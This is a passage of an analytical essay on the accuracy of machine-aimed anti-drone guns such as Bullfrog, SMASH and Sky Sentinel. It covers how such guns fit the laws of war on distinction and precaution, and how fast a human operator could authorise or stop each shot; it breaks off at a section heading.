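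Closed-loop spotting always corrects the aim late. The National Research Council gives the rounds a muzzle velocity of 1.1 kilometres per second, so they take about a second to reach a missile a kilometre away. The gun fires about 75 rounds in that second, all with the old error. The missile is closer by then, but the first corrected rounds still take most of another second to arrive. Closed-loop spotting therefore works on errors that last longer than the rounds' flight, such as a bent mount or a steady wind.

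Weiss recommends relying on ordinary tracking and prediction for a target that turns, because a turn appears sooner and more clearly in the tracking data than in the misses. When several guns fire at the same target, each system also has to distinguish its own rounds from the others'.

Closed-loop spotting also has to measure misses before it can correct the aim, so the early rounds of a badly aimed burst are in effect test shots. Over open water this wastes little more than ammunition, but in a town it's a real drawback. As a partial remedy, Weiss suggests firing a few calibration rounds at chosen points in the sky before any target appears.

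### Bullfrog

Bullfrog, made by the American company Allen Control Systems, is a 300-pound motorised mount that aims an ordinary M240 machine gun using cameras and image-recognition software. A turret of this kind detects a drone, tracks it from frame to frame and aims ahead of it by a calculated distance. A single camera measures direction well but can't measure distance directly, so the turret usually also needs a laser rangefinder, a radar or an estimate based on the drone's apparent size.

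The first well-publicised trials took place at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, in August 2024, at a Defense Department event for new technology. In a release published in the trade magazine Defense and Munitions, Allen Control Systems said that Bullfrog shot down drones "day after day", sometimes several in quick succession. The company did not give the number of drones, attempts or rounds, or the distances.

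The company was more specific about Project Convergence, a US Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in February and March 2025. In its release, also in Defense and Munitions, it claims the gun killed all seven drones within range during a simulated assault through obstacles. An Army captain adjudicated each kill, which makes the count more credible than the company's word alone. But umpires in exercises may rule on simulated shots, and the company doesn't say in the release whether the gun fired live rounds at these drones.

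Seven drones is also a small sample. A gun that brought down only two drones in three would still bring down seven in a row about 6% of the time. The company said the exercise would help it improve how quickly the gun switches between targets and how well it works in low light, so both presumably needed work.

On 20 July 2026 Allen Control Systems announced that the Marine Corps had chosen Bullfrog for L-MADIS, an anti-drone system carried on two light vehicles. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) reports that the Army and Navy already use the gun. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) puts the initial prototype contract at $6.2 million. The selection suggests that Marine Corps officials found the gun promising, and they may well have seen unpublished test data, but their choice adds nothing to the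 published evidence on its accuracy.

The published ranges conflict. Roaten, in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon*, cites the company's website for a maximum effective range of 800 metres and a rate of fire of 850 rounds a minute. The Loadout Room, a site about military equipment, gives "up to 1,500m on point targets". The longer figure may be for the version with the heavier .50-calibre M2 machine gun, which the site lists alongside the M240. If the same gun fires at both ranges, its rounds spread over about 3.5 times as much area at 1,500 metres as at 800, so each round is less than a third as likely to hit a small drone.

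The Loadout Room also credits Bullfrog with "sub-MOA" pointing precision. A minute of angle (MOA) is about 0.3 milliradians, or roughly 23 centimetres at 800 metres. This figure describes how finely the mount can point the barrel, which is one part of aim error, and does not include dispersion.

The company's best-known number is a cost per kill "as low as $10", which is the closest it comes to saying how many rounds Bullfrog needs. If a 7.62-millimetre round costs between 50 cents and a dollar, $10 buys ten to twenty rounds, or about a second of fire. The hypothetical gun in the previous section, with perfect aim and a scatter of 1 milliradian, would need about 23 rounds on average for its first hit on a small drone at 500 metres. So $10 is plausible for a well-aimed gun at closer range or against a bigger drone, and "as low as" probably refers to favourable conditions. In 2024 the company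 described the $10 as an expected cost, not a measured one.

### Sights that hold the shot

SMASH, a rifle sight from the Israeli company Smart Shooter, improves accuracy by limiting when the rifle can fire. According to Wasserbly (2023), the sight's software finds a target in the picture and draws a box around it, and the shooter locks on with a switch on the rifle. The rifle then fires only when the sight is aligned for a hit, including the lead on a moving target. The shooter holds the trigger back, and the sight releases a single round when the barrel crosses the right point (We Are The Mighty, *SMASH2000*).

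A person's hands are never still, so a rifle firing freely fires many rounds while the barrel is pointing slightly wrong. The sight blocks those shots, which removes most of the aim error. It also greatly reduces the rate of fire, and the shooter may wait a while for a shot or never get one. The sight doesn't reduce dispersion or the risk that the target turns during the bullet's flight, but both are small at a couple of hundred metres.

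The Dutch army tested the SMASH sight in the Austrian mountains, in fog and blowing snow. sUAS News' *Dutch Army Tests Smart Shooter’s SMASH solution in the Austrian high mountains* (2021) says the robotics platoon of the 13th Light Brigade ran the test. According to SourceSecurity, the platoon hit all 67 drone targets, both hovering and moving, at ranges of up to 200 metres, with no more than three shots each. The Dutch forces posted about the trial themselves, but the trade coverage reads like promotion for the sight, and the numbers may have come through its maker.

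The result is believable. If a rifle scatters its rounds by half a milliradian, one perfectly timed shot at 200 metres hits a drone with a 15-centimetre radius about two times in three, and three shots hit it at least once about 97% of the time. Smart Shooter claims a 95% hit rate, which must depend heavily on the range and the size of the target. Janes reports that the British Army has ordered 500 of the sights.

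A turret can achieve some of this restraint by firing very short bursts. The Ukrainian turret Predator fires one to four rounds at a time and carries 700. In UNITED24 Media's *This Ukrainian AI Weapon Can Shoot Down Over 100 Drones*, the developer says this is "theoretically" enough for more than 100 small attack drones, or about seven rounds per drone. The estimate is based on burst length, not on a count of drones shot down.

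### Turrets in Ukraine

Ukraine has the most combat experience with camera-guided gun turrets. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel turret carries a heavy machine gun such as the 12.7-millimetre M2 Browning and fires ordinary bullets. Radar gives a drone's rough position, cameras then find it, and software calculates how far ahead of it to aim. In May 2025 the developers told Kabachynskyi that one prototype had shot down four Shaheds, the propeller-driven attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. They also said the turret had hit targets a fifth of a Shahed's size in field tests. They didn't say how many drones the prototype had fired at and missed.

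By October 2026 more than 12 of the turrets were guarding Kyiv, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*. The Lithuanian news site Lrytas' *Žaidimas keičiasi* (2026) reports hundreds of heavy-calibre turrets across Ukraine. Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* reports that Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, confirmed that such turrets had shot down Russia's jet-powered Geran-5 drones. Ihnat had doubted that a machine gun could do this, and he stressed that the turrets' range is short. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026), a summary of a paper on the turret, lists short range and bad weather as the turret's main weaknesses.

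Ihnat's confirmation is the best evidence that machine aiming works against fast targets in war, because it comes from the user rather than the maker. But the user is a government at war, which has reasons to advertise success, and the confirmation includes no hit rate. UNITED24 Media reports that Russia launched 63,000 attack drones in the first nine months of 2026. Outsiders can't tell what share the turrets stopped without knowing how many of those drones came within a turret's range.

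The turrets probably benefit from where Ukraine places them. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian reserve officer, told The New Voice of Ukraine (*How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds*, 2026) that they stand close to the power stations and bridges that the drones attack. On its final approach a drone flies low, and it may slow down to steer onto its target, as one did when it attacked a bridge in Kyiv. The gun therefore gets a closer and slower target than it would in the open.

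A smaller Ukrainian turret protects troops near the front. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret* that it detects and tracks drones and calculates their flight path. Unmanned Airspace identifies the maker as UFORCE and the gun as a 7.62-millimetre FN MAG or M240, with an effective range of up to 800 metres. That matches the shorter range given for Bullfrog, which uses the same gun.

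Ukrainian units also put machine guns on tracked and wheeled ground robots, which soldiers mostly drive and fire by remote control. Accounts of these robots tend to describe positions held or attacks driven off. These accounts may show that the robots are useful, but they contain little information about accuracy and even less about machine aiming.

### Stray rounds, false targets and people on the ground

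None of these tests or combat reports records where the missed rounds landed. This hardly matters on a military range, but a .50-calibre bullet can travel more than six kilometres, and in Kyiv most of the ground within that distance is city. A presidential adviser told residents to stay behind interior walls while the turrets are firing. Khrapchynskyi attributed the danger to falling wreckage and warheads that explode on the way down, and said that the turrets fire only into the air, but bullets that miss their targets also fall to the ground.

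The evidence on false targets is even thinner. Sky Sentinel's developers say that it can tell a bird from a Shahed, but they don't give an error rate. Measuring one would require running the turret for weeks under a sky with birds and friendly aircraft, and counting how often it marked the wrong thing. In 1977 trials on the destroyer USS Bigelow, Phalanx picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands under heavy jamming, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. Islands are a harder background than open sky, but an incoming missile is unusually easy to separate from them because it moves so fast.

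People on the ground are much harder to recognise than drones in the air. A drone has a clear outline against a plain sky, with few other objects of its size nearby. A person may be lying down or half hidden behind a wall, with other people close by. A bullet that misses will also hit whatever is behind the target. Even so, company footage described by TechSpot shows Bullfrog switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground, with no visible safeguard against selecting people. UFORCE's turret also recognises ground targets. The trials above include no reported results against people or human-shaped targets.

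Smart Shooter advertises SMASH for shooting at someone who is hiding behind a hostage. The shooter pulls the trigger, and the computer picks the moment to fire. Better timing could well make such a shot safer than one by an unaided, nervous shooter. But the gun fires some time after the shooter decides to, and if the sight checks only that the barrel is aligned with the target, it won't hold fire when the hostage moves into the line of fire.

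## Does a more accurate gun discriminate better?

A more accurate gun discriminates better only if a person or software has chosen the right target, in which case fewer rounds hit bystanders. If the choice is wrong, better aim makes the mistake deadlier. The laws of war set no minimum accuracy for guns. They regulate attacks, so firing the same machine-aimed gun may be lawful at sea but unlawful in a crowded market.

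### Hitting the target and choosing it

Accuracy is how close the rounds land to the intended point. Discrimination is how well a weapon and its users direct force at lawful targets and spare everybody else. Either can be poor when the other is good.

| | Rounds land where the gun or launcher aimed | Rounds scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Right target | A guided rocket destroys an attack drone over open water | A burst hits a gunman and also a bystander |
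| Wrong target | A guided missile destroys a school that planners took for a military building | A gunner mistakes a farm truck for an armed one and sprays both the truck and the house behind it |

The clearest recent example of precisely hitting the wrong target is probably the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that an initial internal US investigation found American forces probably responsible. Officials preparing the target files appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence, and the school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Iranian officials say the strike killed more than 175 children and teachers.

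*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article that relays a Bloomberg investigation, adds that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. According to the article, the unreleased Pentagon review also attributes the strike to old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. President Trump has said "I don't think it was us", and in October *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that the Pentagon would hold back its findings until after the midterm elections. If the leaks are right, the missiles hit the target the planners chose, so better guidance would not have saved anyone.

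A burst can hit both its lawful target and a bystander. Suppose the hypothetical gun from earlier, with perfect aim and a scatter of 1 milliradian, fires at a gunman 500 metres away who has a bystander one metre to the side. If we treat each person as a disc 25 centimetres in radius, a 20-round burst hits the gunman at least once about 92% of the time and the bystander about 30% of the time. At 250 metres, five rounds give the same chance of hitting the gunman but only about a 0.3% chance of hitting the bystander. A gun with half the scatter would achieve the same with five rounds from 500 metres.

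Accuracy therefore matters a great deal to the bystander. But if the "gunman" is really a man carrying a broom, the gun hits him 92% of the time in both cases, and a gun that scattered its rounds more widely would have been less dangerous to him.

### The rules on distinction and precaution

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It had 175 parties as of June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Parallel rules in customary law still bind states whether or not they joined the treaty. According to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), these customary rules apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

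Four provisions bear most directly on a gun:

- Article 48 requires the warring parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. They may direct operations only against military objectives.
- Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker doesn't direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon or method that nobody can direct at one, or uses a weapon or method whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires.
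- Article 51(5)(b) also counts an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This is the rule of proportionality.
- Article 57 requires precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive.

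Wood (2026) points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that none of these rules forbids an attack simply because the attacker expects civilians to die. So the burst that kills a gunman and a bystander may be lawful, depending on the military value of the gunman's death and on whether the soldiers could have moved closer, fired fewer rounds or waited for the bystander to leave.

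The law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a burst can be unlawful even if it hurts nobody, or lawful even if it kills a hidden child. That information should include the gun's measured scatter. A commander who has the figures, or could easily have got them, can hardly claim to be surprised when rounds land two metres from the target.

### Is scattered automatic fire indiscriminate?

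Whether automatic fire is indiscriminate depends on how large its scatter is compared with the distance to the nearest civilians. A gunner can direct a machine gun at a specific truck or trench, and most of the rounds that miss will land nearby. If nineteen rounds out of twenty miss on an empty plain, they endanger nobody, but in a packed market the gunner may be unable to direct the same gun at one person from the same range.

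A burst covers a long, thin strip of ground that soldiers call the beaten zone. By 800 metres, a 7.62-millimetre bullet descends at a slope of roughly one in fifty, so two bullets whose paths differ in height by one metre land about 50 metres apart on level ground. Somebody standing 30 metres behind the target is therefore in much more danger than somebody three metres to the side. An operator who checks only either side of the target in the camera image can overlook the people most at risk.

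Suppressive fire is a harder case, because the gunner may not expect to hit anyone. It is meant to keep enemy soldiers from shooting or moving while friendly troops advance or withdraw. If troops are taking fire from a particular window, shooting at that window is an attack on a specific military objective even when nobody is visible in it. But nobody has picked out a specific objective if the troops shoot into every window on the street to find out who shoots back.

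Article 51(5)(a) also prohibits attackers who bombard a town from treating several clearly separate military objectives as one. The treaty's drafters had bombs and shells in mind, but it would be hard to defend a gunner who swept one long burst across the apartments between two enemy positions.

Most machine-aimed guns are designed to hit an object they are tracking, which is close to the opposite of suppressive fire. A computer could hold a stream of bullets on one window, probably more tightly than a soldier could. But the camera may show only a window, so someone who knows where the shooting came from would probably have to choose it.

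### The 200-metre margin in the Gotovina case

International courts have said very little about how far from its target a stray round may land, and the best-known attempt to set a distance concerned artillery. The ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary for Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* (2012), from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, describes how Croatian forces shelled four towns during Operation Storm, their 1995 campaign to take the Krajina region. The trial judges decided that a shell fired at a lawful target would land within 200 metres of it, and they counted every shell that landed farther from a target they considered lawful as evidence of an unlawful attack. Largely on that basis, they sentenced Gotovina, the general in command, to 24 years in prison and Markač, who commanded the special police, to 18.

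The appeal judges held unanimously that the 200-metre margin was an error because no trial evidence supported it. Experts had testified that wind and air temperature affect the guns' accuracy. The trial judges had acknowledged that they lacked enough evidence about these conditions in each town, but applied the same margin in all four. The appeal judges then overturned the convictions, with two judges dissenting.

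The full judgement (ICTY, 2012) records widely differing estimates of error from the witnesses. One gave 18 to 60 metres for similar weapons, another gave 70 to 75 metres for the Croatian 130-millimetre guns, and a third considered 400 metres acceptable for a first shot. If we treat these figures as the radius that contains half the shells, an error of 75 metres would put fewer than one shell in a hundred more than 200 metres off, while an error of 400 metres would put more than four in five that far off. A crater 250 metres from the nearest barracks would therefore be strong evidence of unlawful aim if the error was 75 metres, but almost no evidence if it was 400 metres.

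The defence argued that a 400-metre margin would leave only 13 impacts outside the permissible zone. The prosecution replied that 200 metres was already generous to the accused, and that some shells had landed 700 to 800 metres from any identified lawful target. A majority of the appeal judges also thought the gunners might have been shooting at moving military or police vehicles in Knin, the largest of the four towns, and a shell aimed at a vehicle can land far from every target on the map.

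The ruling did not make 200 metres, or any other distance, a legal limit. In practice, anyone inferring intent from misses needs evidence of how that weapon scatters at that range and in those conditions. A machine-aimed gun could provide such evidence unusually well if it recorded the tracked object and barrel direction for each burst. Investigators could then tell whether a dead civilian was the target or was hit by a stray round.

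### Must an army use its most precise weapon near civilians?

Some people read Article 57 as obliging an army that owns precision weapons to use them in towns. If a guided weapon would achieve the same result and kill fewer civilians, an attacker who chooses an unguided one has not minimised the harm. The main counter-argument is that the article requires only "feasible" precautions and mentions no class of weapon. Supplies of guided munitions are limited, and an army may need to save some for later. A blanket duty would also fall mostly on rich armies, and it could give others a reason not to buy precision weapons.

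Wood answers by comparing the weapons available for each attack. In Wood's example, an enemy command centre in a city contains soldiers and five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. The target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker has a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, and a small autonomous drone armed with a gun. The drone recognises uniforms reliably but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five civilians. Wood concludes that the attacker may lawfully use the drone but not the bomb.

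Wood allows exceptions. The bomb may be permissible if the attacker needs the drone intact for another mission. A very large military advantage can also justify a less precise weapon. This seems a better reading of the article than a blanket duty, because attackers must still compare weapons but can take limited supplies into account.

The comparison doesn't always favour the more precise weapon, because a guided bomb's blast can kill people whom a short burst would not hit. Article 57 also covers methods, so it applies to how long a burst lasts and which way the gun points. If a gun's computer could limit a burst to five rounds and the operator allowed a hundred for no military reason, the operator would probably breach the duty even if the gun was the right choice of weapon.

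### Can a machine recognise whom it may shoot?

Wood argues more broadly that distinction governs how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. A rifle can't distinguish a soldier from a civilian, and nobody thinks that makes rifles illegal. Attackers have to make that distinction, partly by knowing what their weapon does reliably and using it only where that is good enough. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes misidentifies a bulldozer as a tank may be lawful to use in a desert but not beside a building site.

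Many targets are easy to recognize. A gun that fires only at objects approaching a ship at the speed of a missile doesn't need to identify civilians. Wood is also fairly optimistic about software's ability to distinguish human targets. In a war between uniformed armies, software can match clothing to an enemy uniform. Where fighters dress like civilians, it can hold fire until someone points a weapon at friendly troops or civilians, as soldiers often have a legal duty to do.

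Article 36 disagreed in a 2019 briefing note on targeting people. Legal categories such as "taking a direct part in hostilities" require judgements about the situation, and the organisation doubts that anybody can turn them into sensor readings. Detecting a firearm is not enough to show that its holder is a lawful target, even when combined with clothing, gestures and location. In many civil wars, ordinary people carry guns to protect themselves. Wood's test of a pointed weapon partly answers this objection, but from several hundred metres it is much harder to work out where a rifle is pointing, and at whom, than to detect the rifle.

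Surrender may be easier to recognise than hostile intent. Article 41 protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, so the machine has to recognise signals rather than infer thoughts. Wood lists dropping weapons and raising hands, or showing a white flag, and cites claims that some South Korean sentry guns already recognise several such signs. However, a gun that recognises these signs in a demonstration may still miss them through smoke or from a man with one working arm.

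The same article protects people whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves. Wood argues that the duty to spare them depends on what the attacker can know. A soldier clearing a trench can see that an enemy is helpless, while a pilot strafing the trench usually can't, so the law requires less of the pilot. But Wood accepts that an autonomous weapon arguably needs either at least a minimal ability to recognise the wounded or to be used in a way that rules out killing them, such as in a single strike.

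That concession matters for an automatic gun because it can fire again. If the first bullet of a half-second burst disables someone, neither a computer nor a soldier could react in time to stop the next six. There would be time to withhold a second burst at the person lying on the ground. But software that selected the person by uniform will still detect the uniform, so without a separate check for injury it may well keep firing until the person no longer looks like a soldier.

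The mops and telephones in Wood's example raise a further objection, which is that the bomb kills cleaners because they are near the target, but the drone selects and shoots them. Wood replies that the attacker directs both weapons at the same command centre, with the same intention and the same knowledge that civilians will die. The drone carries out a process that a person started, and it isn't an agent that could commit a breach of its own.

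This reply works reasonably well for one building with a known number of people in it, but it is less convincing for a gun that guards a street for a month and targets whoever matches the profile. The commander doesn't know how many people will walk past with brooms, and so can't estimate the expected harm. An estimate would also require knowing how often the software selects the wrong thing. Wood acknowledges that an autonomous weapon without limits on time and area could be gravely dangerous.

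Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who perceives accurately and stays calm, whereas real soldiers are biased, frightened and often wrong. On this view, machines will eventually comply with the law better than people do. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, also expects autonomous weapons to improve compliance, provided that designers build in suitable controls and experienced operators use them.

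Bo, in a reply to Heller, rejects the comparison between humans and machines altogether and disputes the claim that machines will reach unprecedented accuracy in targeting. The evidence doesn't settle the matter. Heller is surely right about soldiers' failings, but we can't infer from them how often a particular gun would shoot a civilian, and the published trials of machine-aimed guns include no results against people.

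Even with better data, states and experts would still disagree about what international humanitarian law requires. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) found that some think the law regulates only effects, so any mix of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. Others think it also requires people to make certain judgements themselves. The paper concludes that, on either view, users must be able to foresee what the weapon will do, limit its effects and trace them back to somebody responsible. For a gun, that means knowing how widely its shots scatter and how often it identifies false targets, and restricting where it can point.

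### A mistaken order, and the sky against the street

Human judgement is the usual alternative, and *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes how it can fail. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, about twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they shot at the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

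Shooting one's own side by mistake does not breach the rules on distinction, which protect civilians and enemies who are out of the fight, but it involves the same failure to recognize who the target is. Ramos had well-trained soldiers, several sources of information and the authority to refuse, which is more than many proposals for human control would guarantee.

Ramos thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision. The incident supports the first claim better than the second. A machine that received the same reports might have fired too, though it might also have had the exact location of every friendly soldier. The advantage of having a person in charge showed mainly afterwards, when Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.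 We can't tell from one incident whether people or machines make such mistakes more often.

Ramos's stronger argument compares the open sky, which is uncluttered and fairly predictable, with a city street. In a war, a street contains rubble, burned-out cars, frightened civilians and enemies trying to disguise themselves. A child crouching at the roadside could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers interpret such scenes from context, while software compares them with patterns it has learned. Soldiers may misinterpret them, but this difference explains why good results against drones are little evidence of how well a gun would discriminate among people.

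### Where a machine-aimed gun could meet the rules

Missiles and attack drones over open water are the easiest targets to justify, although the crew still has to check for aircraft and for ships downrange. Small drones over a battlefield that civilians have left are about as easy to justify, provided that the gun can distinguish them from friendly drones.

Recognising an attack drone may be just as easy over a city, but stray bullets fall among people. Firing can still be proportionate, because a drone that gets through may destroy a block of flats. The gun's users would have to take the precautions available to them, such as shorter bursts, self-destructing ammunition, blocked firing directions and warnings to take shelter. If an available guided interceptor would put fewer people at risk, Article 57 would favour using it.

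Vehicles fall somewhere in between. Using a gun against armoured vehicles in open country could probably meet the rules, if its users knew there were no tractors or ambulances nearby and switched it off when that changed. An ordinary truck is a much worse target for a machine to select, because armies and civilians drive the same models.

The most plausible setting for using such a gun against people is a closed military zone with no civilians in it. Even there, the gun would need to recognise surrender and stop firing at the wounded. Article 36 objects that such zones reverse the burden of proof, because the law presumes that a person of doubtful status is a civilian, but anyone who strays inside has to show that they are not a target. Fences and warning signs make mistakes rarer, but they don't change the legal presumption.

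In an inhabited street, there is a good case for letting a machine aim a gun but a poor one for letting it select the target. If a soldier has identified a gunman, a computer that waits for the right moment and fires five rounds instead of twenty could spare a person standing next to the gunman. Letting the machine identify the gunman would require evidence of how often it selects the wrong person in similar streets.

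## Can a person authorise every shot?

A person can authorise every shot only if the gun waits for the operator's decision before each one, and it then loses most of its rate of fire. At full rate, an M240 fires its next round before the operator can react to the last one, and Phalanx fires about five times as fast. Slowing the gun gives the operator time but does not guarantee a good decision. People who approve nearly every shot become bad at refusing, and people who are unsure tend to accept a machine's answer.

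### Reaction time and the gap between rounds

At 850 rounds a minute, an M240 fires every 71 milliseconds. General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems lists two settings for Phalanx, 3,000 and 4,500 rounds a minute, which leave 20 and 13 milliseconds between shots.

*Mental chronometry in officer involved shootings* (Hough, 2017) divides a human reaction into identifying what has appeared, selecting a response and carrying it out. Selecting takes longer when there are more options (Hick's law). Pressing a button when a light comes on is therefore about the fastest thing an operator can do. Choosing between firing and holding fire takes longer, and recognising whether a figure is a friend usually takes longer still.

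Police1's *Can cops really avoid 'extra' shots?* describes timings by the Force Science Institute, which studies and teaches police use of force. In the tests, 102 experienced Arizona officers aimed non-firing pistols at a board of coloured lights, with a finger already on the trigger. When they only had to pull the trigger once when a green light came on, they took 0.25 seconds on average to start the pull. The fastest time was 0.17 seconds, long enough for an M240 to fire two more rounds and Phalanx about a dozen. When they had to fire only if all three bulbs in a cluster lit up, the average rose to 0.56 seconds. They were faster, at 0.46 seconds, in a busier test with distracting lights, because they had learned to anticipate the pattern.

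These tests mainly measure speed, and lights are much easier to tell apart than people. In a simulated shooting task in *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (Wilson, Head and colleagues, 2015), students fired about 1.1 seconds after the signal for a person to step into a doorway. That includes the time the person took to appear, so recognition was somewhat faster.

| Time that passes | Rounds at 850 a minute | Rounds at 3,000 | Rounds at 4,500 |
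|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s (reacting to a light) | 3–4 | 12–13 | 19 |
| 0.5 s (a plausible delay in stopping) | 7 | 25 | 37 |
| 0.56 s (a simple decision about lights) | 8 | 28 | 42 |
| 1.1 s (a person appears and the student fires) | 16 | 55 | 82 |

A person can move a finger faster than they can make a decision. Bill Lewinski, who directs the Force Science Institute, told Police Magazine that an officer can fire a semi-automatic pistol four times in one second. An operator could probably tap an "approve" button that fast, but most of the taps would carry out an earlier decision.

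To really approve each round, an operator would also need to know what the previous one did. If the operator waits three-quarters of a second for an M240's bullet to travel 500 metres and then needs 0.56 seconds to decide, the gun fires about 46 rounds a minute. An operator who approves rounds faster than that doesn't know whether an earlier round has hit.

### Stopping a burst

An operator who can't approve each round but hopes to cut a burst short still needs time to stop. Hough points out that to stop pulling a trigger is itself an action, and that it depends on finishing the pull already under way.

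In another part of the Force Science experiment, officers pulled the trigger repeatedly while a light was on and had to stop as soon as it went out. Some stopped at once, but on average they fired one more round and started another pull. The slowest pulled the trigger six more times. The officers knew the signal was coming and had nothing else to watch for. The researchers estimate that an officer who took 0.56 seconds to react would fire three or four extra rounds.

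Lewinski has a stake in these findings. Police Magazine credits his experiments with keeping a California officer from being charged over a fatal shooting in the back, and slow stopping times help officers in such cases. But the conclusion for automatic guns hardly depends on the exact figure. Even if people could stop in 0.15 seconds, an M240 would fire two more rounds in that time and Phalanx eleven.

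A pistol needs another trigger pull for every extra round, but an automatic gun keeps firing until it is stopped. If an operator takes half a second to stop it, the M240 fires 7 more rounds and Phalanx about 37 at its faster setting. Phalanx rounds leave the barrel at about 1.1 kilometres per second, so even without slowing down they would take about 1.4 seconds to reach a target 1,500 metres away. In a burst longer than that, about 100 rounds are in the air at any moment. So when the operator first sees a reason to stop, nearly 140 rounds are either already in the air or will be fired before the gun stops, about a tenth of its 1,550-round magazine.

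A remote link adds delay because the picture takes time to reach the operator and the command takes time to return. The delay varies a great deal with the equipment. If a local radio link adds 0.2 seconds in total, the M240 fires 3 more rounds and Phalanx fires 15 more. A link through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, adds nearly half a second in signal travel alone, not counting video compression. With a half-second human reaction, the total is about one second, in which the M240 fires 14 rounds and Phalanx fires more than 70.

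The gun's own computer can keep the barrel on the target during that second, so the delay need not make the gun less accurate. But someone running at four metres per second can enter the line of fire from four metres away before the operator's command to stop takes effect.

### Judgement when firing is the usual answer

A person who answers in time can still answer wrongly. In the Force Science tests, the officers made mistakes in 3% of rounds when they watched a row of light clusters for one that was fully lit, and in 8% when they had to recognise a pattern across the board. People make far more errors in experiments with human targets, especially when firing is nearly always the right response.

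Wilson and colleagues had students with infrared guns repeatedly clear nine areas on one floor of a building. A research assistant waited in each area and aimed a gun at whoever came in. Assistants wearing hats were enemies, and the rest were friends. The students shot 3.6% of the friends they met when 11% of the assistants were enemies, 4.8% when 50% were enemies, and 23.5% when 89% were enemies.

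In a second experiment, thirteen students stood in a hallway while a person in a balaclava repeatedly stepped into a doorway about six metres away. The person wore a cap facing forwards to represent a friend and backwards to represent an enemy. The students shot 1.2% of the friends when friends were common and 32.7% when they were rare. Students who fired faster also shot more friends. Both samples were very small, with results from only seven students in the first experiment, and the students had little experience with firearms.

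Trained soldiers make the same kind of mistake. For *Examining cognition in action*, Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues (2025) recruited 356 US soldiers, most of whom took part in a shooting drill with simulated rifles. The drill showed life-size images for one second each, 25 of someone pointing a weapon and 5 of someone unarmed. One group of soldiers fired at the unarmed people 29% of the time, and the other group 22%. Because the images appeared so briefly, the drill tested speed as well as judgement.

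People still shoot at harmless people by mistake in longer and more realistic scenes. Biggs, Jensen and Kelly (2024), in *Heart rate of fire*, put 18 volunteers through Marine Corps training videos with simulated M4 rifles. In 74 of the 297 runs where they fired and someone harmless was present, they shot at a harmless person. In *A Reasonable Officer*, a study of police in a realistic scenario, 28% of participants made at least one lethal-force error, mostly by shooting a bystander who suddenly pointed a phone at them to film.

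Researchers dispute whether people in tasks where firing is usually correct fail to notice the rare exception or are too ready to respond. Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024) argue against the first explanation in *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*. Wilson and colleagues also attribute the errors to a failure to hold back. If they are right, a slower pace or fewer requests to fire would help more than a sharper camera picture.

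Per-shot authorisation would create many more requests that the operator should approve. Suppose a gun's software marks five enemy drones and five friendly ones, and each enemy drone takes 20 rounds to bring down. An operator asked about each target should approve five requests and refuse five. If the software asks about each round instead, the operator should approve 100 requests and refuse five, so about 95% of the correct answers are yes. If Wilson and colleagues' result carries over from trigger pulls to approvals, asking about every round could make the operator more likely to shoot down a friendly drone.

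### Deferring to the machine

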